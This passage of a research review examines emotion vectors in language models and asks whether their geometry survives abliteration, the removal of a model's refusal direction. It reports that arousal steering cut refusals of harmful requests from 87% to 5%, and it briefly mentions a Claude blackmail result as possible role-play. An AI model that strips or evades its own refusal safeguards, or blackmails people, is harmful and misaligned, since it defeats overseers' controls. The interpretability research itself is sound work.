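On average, the valence correlation was 0.056 higher in the tuned models and the arousal correlation was 0.083 lower. Hollowell had decided in advance to disregard changes smaller than 0.15, so neither counts as a finding. That threshold was stricter than necessary, because it treats the correlations as if they came from different sets of emotions when they came from the same set. Each change went in the same direction at every model size, and a later analysis that accounted for the shared emotions suggested that the changes were not noise. Instruction tuning probably changes the geometry, but only slightly.

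The full tables of cosines support this conclusion. Hollowell scored how well two models' tables agree, with 1 meaning identical. The base and tuned versions scored above 0.99 at every size. Two resampled sets of stories from the same model usually scored 0.9976 or better, so the models differed by more than sampling noise. "Regretful", "guilty" and "remorseful" were among the 13 emotions that moved furthest at each size, but a test of whether moral emotions move more in general was inconclusive.

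The models read the stories as plain text, without a chat template, so the comparison could have missed changes that appear only when a tuned model is answering a user. Two models can also arrange emotion concepts similarly but activate them in different situations. Anthropic reports that Claude's emotion vectors come from pre-training, but further training made "broody" and "gloomy" more active and "enthusiastic" less active.

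### Why arousal replicates less well

In base Gemma 2 27B, the second component correlated with arousal at 0.67, almost the same as in Claude. But Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, because the result depended on the layer and the set of emotions analyzed.

Part of the problem is that the second component has a close rival. It carried 13.4% of the variance in that model, and the third carried 11.6%. If two components carry equal variance, any pair of perpendicular directions in their plane describes the vectors equally well, and small differences in the data decide which pair the analysis returns. In base Gemma 2 27B, the best combination of the two components had a correlation of 0.75 with arousal. If the pair had settled at 45° to that combination, each component would have had a correlation of only about

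0.75 × cos 45° ≈ 0.53

although the emotion vectors themselves would be the same. Sofroniew and colleagues likewise found that arousal in Claude was spread over the second and third components, in proportions that varied by layer.

Changing the set of emotions can rotate the components in this way. When Hollowell repeated the analysis with only the 45 rated emotions, arousal moved to the third component in all six Gemma 2 models. It correlated with that component at 0.67 to 0.77, so the models still represented arousal. The correlations also depend on the layer. In the smallest base model, the correlation between arousal and the second component was 0.50 at the planned layer and 0.66 at the next one. That difference of 0.16 is nearly as large as the difference between the 2B and 27B base models.

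The correlation for arousal also depends on which stories the models read. Van der Ben and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma-4 with stories written by Gemma-4, but no more than 0.21 in either model with stories written by Apertus. Apertus had higher correlations with Gemma-4's stories than with its own, so the difference can't be explained by each model processing its own writing best. The researchers suspect that Gemma-4's stories vary more in intensity and contain more bodily signs of arousal, but they did not check this.

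Valence may be easier to recover because individual words convey it. Stories about joy tend to use different words from stories about grief, but the difference between irritation and rage may depend more on what happens in the story. Hollowell mentions a similar explanation but could not test it.

### How much word vectors can explain

A static word vector is a list of numbers that summarises which other words a word tends to occur with. It is the same in every sentence, so "sharp" has one vector for both a sharp pain and a sharp suit. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how well such vectors can identify emotions without a language model.

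Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions, which a Qwen model had written under the prompt from the Claude study. The set already excluded texts that named an emotion. Barenholtz represented each story by the average of its words' vectors, which ignores word order, then built a direction for each emotion from stories on some topics and tested it on stories about others. The directions distinguished one emotion from the other eleven with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing. Even directions built from the emotion words alone captured a substantial share of the signal.

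Stories about grief share many words even if none of them contains "grief", so forbidding the writer to name an emotion does not rule out an explanation based on vocabulary.

Hollowell found something similar inside Gemma 2. Before the first layer runs, the model looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one fixed list of numbers per token. Hollowell built emotion vectors from these lists alone. In the six models, their first component correlated with valence at 0.48 to 0.51, compared with 0.71 to 0.78 two-thirds of the way through the network. For arousal, the correlations were only 0.13 to 0.18, so most of the arousal axis must come from what the layers compute.

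In base Gemma 2 27B, "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.960 in the embedding table and 0.987 at the later layer. Across all pairs, the cosines in the embedding table already agreed with those at the later layer at 0.88. Because the embedding table is only a lookup table, this makes the agreement of more than 0.99 between base and tuned models on the same measure less impressive.

Much simpler representations also have a human-like geometry and can identify emotions in stories, so neither property is good evidence that emotion vectors capture a richer concept than word associations. Sofroniew and colleagues may still be right to interpret the vectors as "encoding the broad concept of a particular emotion". Barenholtz adds that averaged word vectors are a lower bound on what word associations can explain, and that language models outperform them on several tests.

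Some of the evidence from Claude is harder to explain by vocabulary. In one test, a user reports having taken Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose varies between prompts. As the dose becomes dangerous, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active. Changing the number would also change an average of word vectors, but by the same amount whether the number referred to milligrams of a drug or steps walked. Claude must have combined the number with its context.

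The objection also doesn't undermine the steering results, because comparing what can be read from word vectors doesn't test what happens when researchers change a model's activations. Adding the "blissful" or "desperate" vector changed Claude's behaviour. But this doesn't show that the vectors represent more than word associations, because later layers might use those associations to predict the next word. To find out, researchers could split each emotion vector into a part that word associations predict and a remainder, then steer with each separately.

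### What the vectors do not show about feeling

A valence axis shows that a model arranges emotion concepts by pleasantness, but it does not show that anything is pleasant for the model. People can sort emotion words this way without feeling the emotions, and the words are already partly arranged this way in Gemma's embedding table, before the model has computed anything. Sofroniew and colleagues state that their results do not imply subjective experience. They use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion, and that depend on internal representations of emotion concepts.

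In the review *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) asks whether language models have functional valence. A state has functional valence if it plays the same causal role in thought and action as pleasant or unpleasant states, whether or not it is conscious. The question matters partly because many philosophers think a being has moral status if it can have pleasant or unpleasant conscious experiences. On that view, functional valence is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of moral status.

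Williams reviews the Claude study and two others, and accepts that they found internal states that influence behaviour. But Williams argues that the experiments leave important aspects of valence untested and do not adequately separate valence from preferences, value judgements, attributions of valence to others, and role-play.

The steering experiment with 64 activities illustrates the difficulty because it measured choices, and a preference need not involve pleasure. Someone may prefer filling in a tax return to paying a fine without enjoying either. Adding "blissful" might also have changed a value judgement by making an activity seem more worthwhile.

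The emotions these vectors represent are hard to attribute to the model itself because the vectors come from stories about other people. To continue a story about a frightened character, a model needs to represent the character's fear, but it need not be afraid. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for representations specific to the assistant's own emotions and found no significant ones. Claude appeared to use the same representations for the assistant, the user and fictional characters. The blackmail result could therefore be role-play, with the model writing what a desperate character would do.

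In one of the other studies, Ren and colleagues asked each model more directly which of two conversations had made it happier. They formatted both transcripts as if the model had taken part in them. Across 42 models, these choices had an average correlation of 0.47 with the models' separate ratings of their own happiness. A model could give fairly consistent answers by judging which conversation most people would have found more pleasant, so this method doesn't separate valence from attribution either.

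Claude's emotion vectors also differ from human moods in duration, mostly representing the emotion relevant to the current or next few words. When Claude writes a story, they represent the character's emotions and may return to the assistant's afterwards. Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent activity that represented an emotional state of the assistant. They note that the model could still track such a state by using attention to look back at earlier tokens, so this finding doesn't settle whether it has one.

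## Whether emotion geometry survives abliteration

Searches up to October 2026 found no published comparison of a model's emotion vectors before and after abliteration. In the closest experiments on abliterated models, Gemma's circuit for detecting injected concepts survived and a Qwen model still denied having feelings, but neither experiment measured the angles between emotion vectors. For now, arguments about whether emotion geometry survives rely on the mathematics of projection and on experiments with unedited models.

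### What projection alone predicts

Let u and v be the vectors for two emotions, each scaled to length 1, and let s be their cosine. Let a and b be their cosines with the refusal direction r. Projection turns u into u − ar and v into v − br. Since r·r = 1, multiplying these gives

(u − ar)·(v − br) = s − ab − ab + ab = s − ab

The projected vectors have lengths of √(1 − a²) and √(1 − b²), so their new cosine is

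(s − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose two emotion vectors have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, and cosines of a and b with the refusal direction. If a is 0.3 and b is −0.2, projecting out the refusal direction raises the cosine between the emotions to 0.56/0.935, or about 0.60, because it removes a component on which they differed. If a and b are both 0.3, the cosine falls to about 0.45, because projection removes a component they shared. If both are 0.05, the cosine barely changes, to 0.499.

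The prediction therefore depends on a and b, and no values for emotion vectors seem to have been published either. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports the refusal direction's cosine with two other directions that might plausibly overlap with it. The cosine was −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model for a persona direction that opposes refusal, and −0.12 and −0.06 for a direction representing the assistant character. Random directions had cosines within 0.05 of zero. If every emotion vector's cosine with the refusal direction is between −0.28 and 0.28, two emotion vectors with a cosine of 0.5 before abliteration will have a cosine between 0.46 and 0.63 afterward.

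Researchers subtract the average over all the emotions from each emotion vector, so the vectors add up to zero, and so do their components along the refusal direction r. If fear has a positive component along r, other emotions must have negative ones, and projecting out r will usually bring fear closer to them.

The main axes should be harder to disturb than individual pairs. Suppose r has a cosine of c with the valence axis and is otherwise at right angles to the emotion vectors. Projecting out r then multiplies the variance along that axis by 1 − c². In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first two components explain about 27% and 14% of the variance, so valence would remain first unless c exceeded about 0.69. Arousal is easier to displace. In base Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found the second and third components close in size, so a cosine of 0.37 with the second would be enough to swap them.

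*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) shows how much the overlap matters in a speech model. It examined directions for four emotions. Anger, happiness and surprise had cosines of 0.89 to 0.94 with a direction that the emotions shared, while sadness had a cosine of only 0.245. Removing the shared direction leaves sadness with 94% of its squared length and the others with 12 to 21%. Steering with what remained of the anger direction produced angry speech less often than no steering, whereas the sadness direction hardly changed. The researchers edited the steering vectors, not the model, and scaled each one back to full length, so steering towards anger failed because the vector no longer pointed that way, not because the push was weaker.

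### Why an edited model can depart from the formula

The formula describes vectors a researcher has already extracted, but an edited model computes new activations, and each layer takes its input from the edited layers before it.

Suppose the first number in an activation is its component along r. After subtracting the average over all emotions, stories about fear have the activation (2, 3, 0) and stories about sadness have (0, 3, 0). In the original model, a later layer adds 4 to the third number whenever the first is above 1. Fear becomes (2, 3, 4) and sadness stays at (0, 3, 0), so the cosine between them is about 0.56. Projecting out r after that layer gives (0, 3, 4) and (0, 3, 0), which have a cosine of 0.60, as the formula predicts.

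In the edited model, the first number is already zero when the later layer runs, so the layer adds nothing. Both emotions end up at (0, 3, 0), with a cosine of 1, so their representations are indistinguishable. Wollschläger and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect among refusal directions, where removing one direction weakened another at right angles to it in later layers.

Later layers could also restore what the edit removes. If a model infers fear from several clues in a story, a later layer might represent that fear again along a direction the edit doesn't touch. Many models also rescale each activation before a layer processes it, so removing a large component makes the remaining components larger after rescaling.

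The choice of text also matters. Researchers extract emotion vectors from harmless stories, which probably activate the refusal direction only weakly. Abliteration might leave the model's representations of fear and anger unchanged in those stories but alter them when a user writes a threatening message.

### Evidence from other kinds of training

Base models already have an emotion geometry, so it doesn't depend on refusal training. This is weaker evidence that the geometry survives abliteration than it seems, because Arditi and colleagues found that base models also have the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. Fear or hostility could therefore overlap with that direction before refusal training.

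*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of six small models, using vectors for 20 emotions and a neutral category. For five of the models, the table of cosines between these vectors was similar in both versions, with rank correlations of 0.918 to 0.985. The correlation for Gemma 3 1B was only 0.190, but comparisons based on angles are unreliable for its base version, in which even unrelated neutral sentences had an average cosine of 0.997.

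Emotion geometry might well survive abliteration if it can survive instruction tuning, which changes a model in many more ways. But abliteration removes one direction completely, and instruction tuning isn't particularly likely to erase a direction that emotions use.

Jeong also compared two instruction-tuned models that behave very differently. When a user kept insisting on a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5 1.5B abandoned its correct one in 80% of scenarios and Llama 3.2 3B in 20%. Llama also followed formatting instructions better, scoring 0.85 to Qwen's 0.61. Yet the correlation between their emotion tables was 0.81, typical for a pair of models in the study. Jeong concludes that such differences in compliance arise downstream of the emotion representations.

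If refusal also arises downstream of emotion representations, removing it should leave them intact. However, Jeong's measure of compliance explicitly excludes refusal of harmful requests, and the result comes from one pair of models with ten scenarios per test. The data would also look the same if emotion representations and compliance were unconnected, so they don't show that one is downstream of the other.

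Instruction tuning can affect some layers more than others. Hollowell compared the emotion tables of base and tuned Gemma 2 models at every layer and measured disagreement as one minus their correlation. In the 2B model, disagreement rose from 0.0042 in the first third of the network to 0.0075 in the last, and the 9B model showed a similar rise. In the 27B model, the rise in the last third came entirely from the final two layers. These changes are tiny, but because they vary by layer, a comparison of edited models should cover the whole network.

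### Links between emotion and refusal

Emotion geometry may not survive abliteration, because experiments have connected emotion with refusal. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found valence and arousal axes among the emotion vectors of Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models, then steered the models along them. Lowering arousal raised the refusal rate from 20% to 86% on one benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and from 8% to 86% on another that tests for exaggerated caution. Raising arousal reduced refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 5%. Steering along random directions had no systematic effect.

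One possible reason is that the arousal axis points partly away from the refusal direction, so adding arousal directly lowers the refusal reading. In that case, a and b would be well away from zero for some emotions, and abliteration would change the geometry. Sun and colleagues propose a different explanation, lexical mediation. Words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "can't", differ in valence and arousal from words such as "sure", so steering along these axes changes how likely the model is to choose them. That could happen without any overlap between emotion vectors and the refusal direction.

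The axis may also track something besides arousal. Its correlation with human arousal ratings of single words was at most 0.23, compared with 0.71 for valence. Steering along the axis did change how aroused the model's writing sounded, so it has some connection to arousal, but its effect on refusal might come from another property.

In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) edited requests rather than a model's activations, adding a first-person statement of feeling before each request and leaving the task unchanged. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised refusals of harmless requests from 17.2% to 21.4%. The activations just before the reply also moved along the refusal direction in both Llama and Qwen3 8B. Harmful requests showed no consistent shift. This is the most direct sign that emotional content and refusal overlap, although the researchers measured it just before the reply, not on the story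 text usually used to derive emotion vectors.

It isn't clear that the refusal direction causes the extra refusals. When Miao and colleagues pushed Llama's activations back along it, the model still refused 21.4% of the harmless requests. Reversing the shift across a wider set of refusal-related directions lowered the rate to 18.8%, but pushing along a random direction lowered it to 19.5%. The emotional wording had added only about four points, so a 0.7-point gap can't show which directions matter.

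Both studies changed emotion and measured the effect on refusal, so they don't show how removing refusal affects emotion. A model's representation of fear might influence whether it refuses without depending on the refusal direction. In that case, abliteration would leave the model's emotion vectors intact and remove only their influence on refusal.

### Removing the emotion directions on purpose

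Another way to judge the risk is to measure how much a model loses when researchers remove the emotion directions themselves. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, did this in Qwen3-VL 8B, which reads images as well as text. They extracted vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise from pictures of faces, then subtracted the average of the six, which left vectors spanning five dimensions. They projected all five dimensions out of the model's activations on each image and had the model identify the emotion. The table shows its percentage accuracy on two sets of faces.

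| What the researchers removed | RAF-DB | AffectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.3 | 98.6 |
| One emotion vector (average of six) | 94.6 | 90.2 |
| The whole emotion span | 81.4 | 78.1 |
| Five random dimensions | 98.8 | 99.0 |

The starting accuracy is high because the team mostly used images that the model had already classified correctly. With seven answers to choose from, including "neutral", guessing would score about 14%. The emotion span clearly helps the model recognise emotions, but most of that ability remained without it. Even if the refusal direction coincided with one of the emotion vectors, removing it might lower accuracy on this test by only 5 to 8 points.

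Abliteration could still do more harm than the table suggests. Xing and colleagues removed the span at only one layer and only at the image positions, so information about emotion could reach the answer by other routes. Abliteration acts throughout the model and could block several of those routes at once.

Random dimensions are also an easy baseline to beat, because removing them may change the activations much less than removing the emotion span does. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, corrected for this in two small Qwen2.5 models that classified text as positive or negative. For each text, they removed just enough of the emotion component to match the size of the change from removing a random space. On tweets, removing emotion lowered accuracy by 2.39 points more than removing random dimensions did in the smaller model, and by 1.10 points more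 in the larger one. On film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, too small to distinguish from zero after correction for multiple tests.

Yet classifiers trained only on the models' emotion readings reached 88.7% and 90.7% accuracy on tweets. The readings contained nearly everything needed for the task, but weakening them reduced the models' performance only a little. The matching may have left much of the emotion component in place, so removing it fully might reduce performance more.

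### What would count as survival

Emotion geometry could survive abliteration in three ways. Emotion vectors extracted from the edited model might have the same cosine similarities to one another as those from the original model. The original vectors might also still work as probes on the edited model, and steering with them might have the same effects on its behaviour. A model can meet any one of these conditions without the others.

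Suppose the vectors for excitement and calm are (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. If a change to the model rotates every vector by a quarter turn, they become (−1, 3) and (1, 3). Their cosine is still 0.8, so the pattern is unchanged. But the dot product of the old and new excitement vectors is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0, so a probe that uses the old vector no longer detects excitement.

Separately trained models can represent the same emotion with very different vectors. Xing and colleagues found that the vectors for the same emotion in Ministral 3 and Qwen3-VL had cosines near zero, although the two models arranged the emotions in related ways. Adding a Ministral vector directly to Qwen barely changed how likely Qwen was to name that emotion, but the vector worked well after the researchers translated it with a map based on how both models responded to neutral faces. An edited model starts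 with its original's weights, so such a complete mismatch between the two is unlikely.

Emotion probes taken from one model can give different readings on a closely related model even when the emotion geometry has hardly changed. Hollowell used the emotion vectors of each tuned Gemma 2 model as probes on both the tuned and base versions, with 500 neutral dialogues as input. After subtracting each model's average activation, Hollowell compared how strongly each emotion registered in the two versions. The correlation was 0.954 at 27B and 0.833 at 2B, but −0.121 at 9B. A few highly variable dimensions caused the disagreement at 9B, even though the two versions' tables of cosines agreed at more than 0.99.

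The similarity between two emotion vectors also doesn't reliably predict whether they will affect behaviour similarly. In Qwen3-VL, emotion vectors from stories had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with those from faces, yet both kinds changed the model's interpretation of a face by similar amounts.

Refusal would be a confusing test of whether emotion geometry still affects behaviour, because abliteration changes refusal by design. But it could help explain how arousal affects refusal. If arousal acts only through the refusal direction, lowering arousal in an abliterated model should no longer cause refusals, even if the arousal axis is intact. If lexical mediation is correct, lowering arousal should still make the model refuse more often.

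### A before-and-after experiment

A direct test would compare an original model with copies that researchers had edited themselves from the same weights, because ready-made edited models can differ from their originals in numerical precision, templates and other details, as Fafuła found. Precision alone can make a large difference. When Jeong used the same method to extract emotion vectors from Mistral 7B at 16-bit and 8-bit precision, the two tables of cosines had a correlation of only 0.215, compared with 0.527 in Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers should record the exact version of the original, verify its weight files, as Hollowell did for Gemma 2, and run every copy with the same software and precision.

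Researchers should also extract the vectors in the same way each time. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports that the cosine between a pain vector and a fear vector was 0.08, 0.12 or 0.58, depending on how the vectors were constructed. Even with the same method, researchers have to choose which model's neutral text data to use for the usual clean-up, which removes directions that vary in neutral text, because abliteration might change those directions. Running the analysis with the original model's clean-up, with each model's own and with none would show whether the result depends on this step.

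The control copies should have random directions removed, or a direction that separates two neutral kinds of text, and this edit should change the activations about as much as abliteration does. Khan and colleagues matched the two edits by weakening the removal they were studying, but a weakened abliteration might leave refusals in place. It would make more sense to enlarge the random edit by removing more dimensions.

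The geometry also varies by chance, depending on which stories are sampled. Hollowell's figure for agreement across resampled stories is 0.9976, so lower agreement between an original and an edited model would reflect more than sampling noise. Higher agreement wouldn't prove that nothing had changed, because both models would read the same stories and much of the noise would cancel. An edit with no effect would give an agreement of exactly 1. The control edits provide a fairer comparison, since those copies would read the same stories too.

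To test the pattern, researchers would extract all 171 emotion vectors from every copy and compare the cosines of the 14,535 pairs. They could first measure each emotion's cosine with the refusal direction and use the formula to predict how each pair's cosine should change. If the changes match the predictions, the edit has done little beyond removing the overlap. Larger or unrelated changes, especially late in the network, would suggest that later layers are responding to the edit. The stories should appear both as plain text and as messages to the assistant, and some should involve threats or crimes, where the refusal reading is likely to be high.

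To test whether the original model's probes still work, researchers would apply them to the edited model's activations on new text. They should compare accuracy, the strength of the readings and the differences that remain after subtracting each model's average. The subtraction matters because the unadjusted readings in the 9B Gemma models agreed at 0.9993 even though the models differed once the averages were removed. If the old probes fail, researchers should train new ones on the edited model. If the new probes succeed, the edit has moved the information without erasing it.

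To test whether emotion vectors still affect behaviour, researchers need a task that the original model never refuses, such as choosing between ordinary activities. They would add each vector at several strengths and check whether it shifts the edited model's preferences as much as the original's. They would also have to check that the output stays coherent, because the edited Gemma in the concept-injection study became incoherent at strengths that the original handled. They should then repeat the test with vectors extracted from the edited model. If only the new vectors work, the model probably still uses emotion concepts but represents them along slightly different directions. If neither set works although the emotion geometry is intact, the edit may have broken the connection between the emotion concepts and the model's choices.

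Gemma 2 would be a convenient place to start because Hollowell has released the emotion vectors and activations for the original models. Researchers would still need several edited copies of each model, each made with a different set of requests. They should then repeat the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the models in which emotional steering and emotional wording have already changed refusal.
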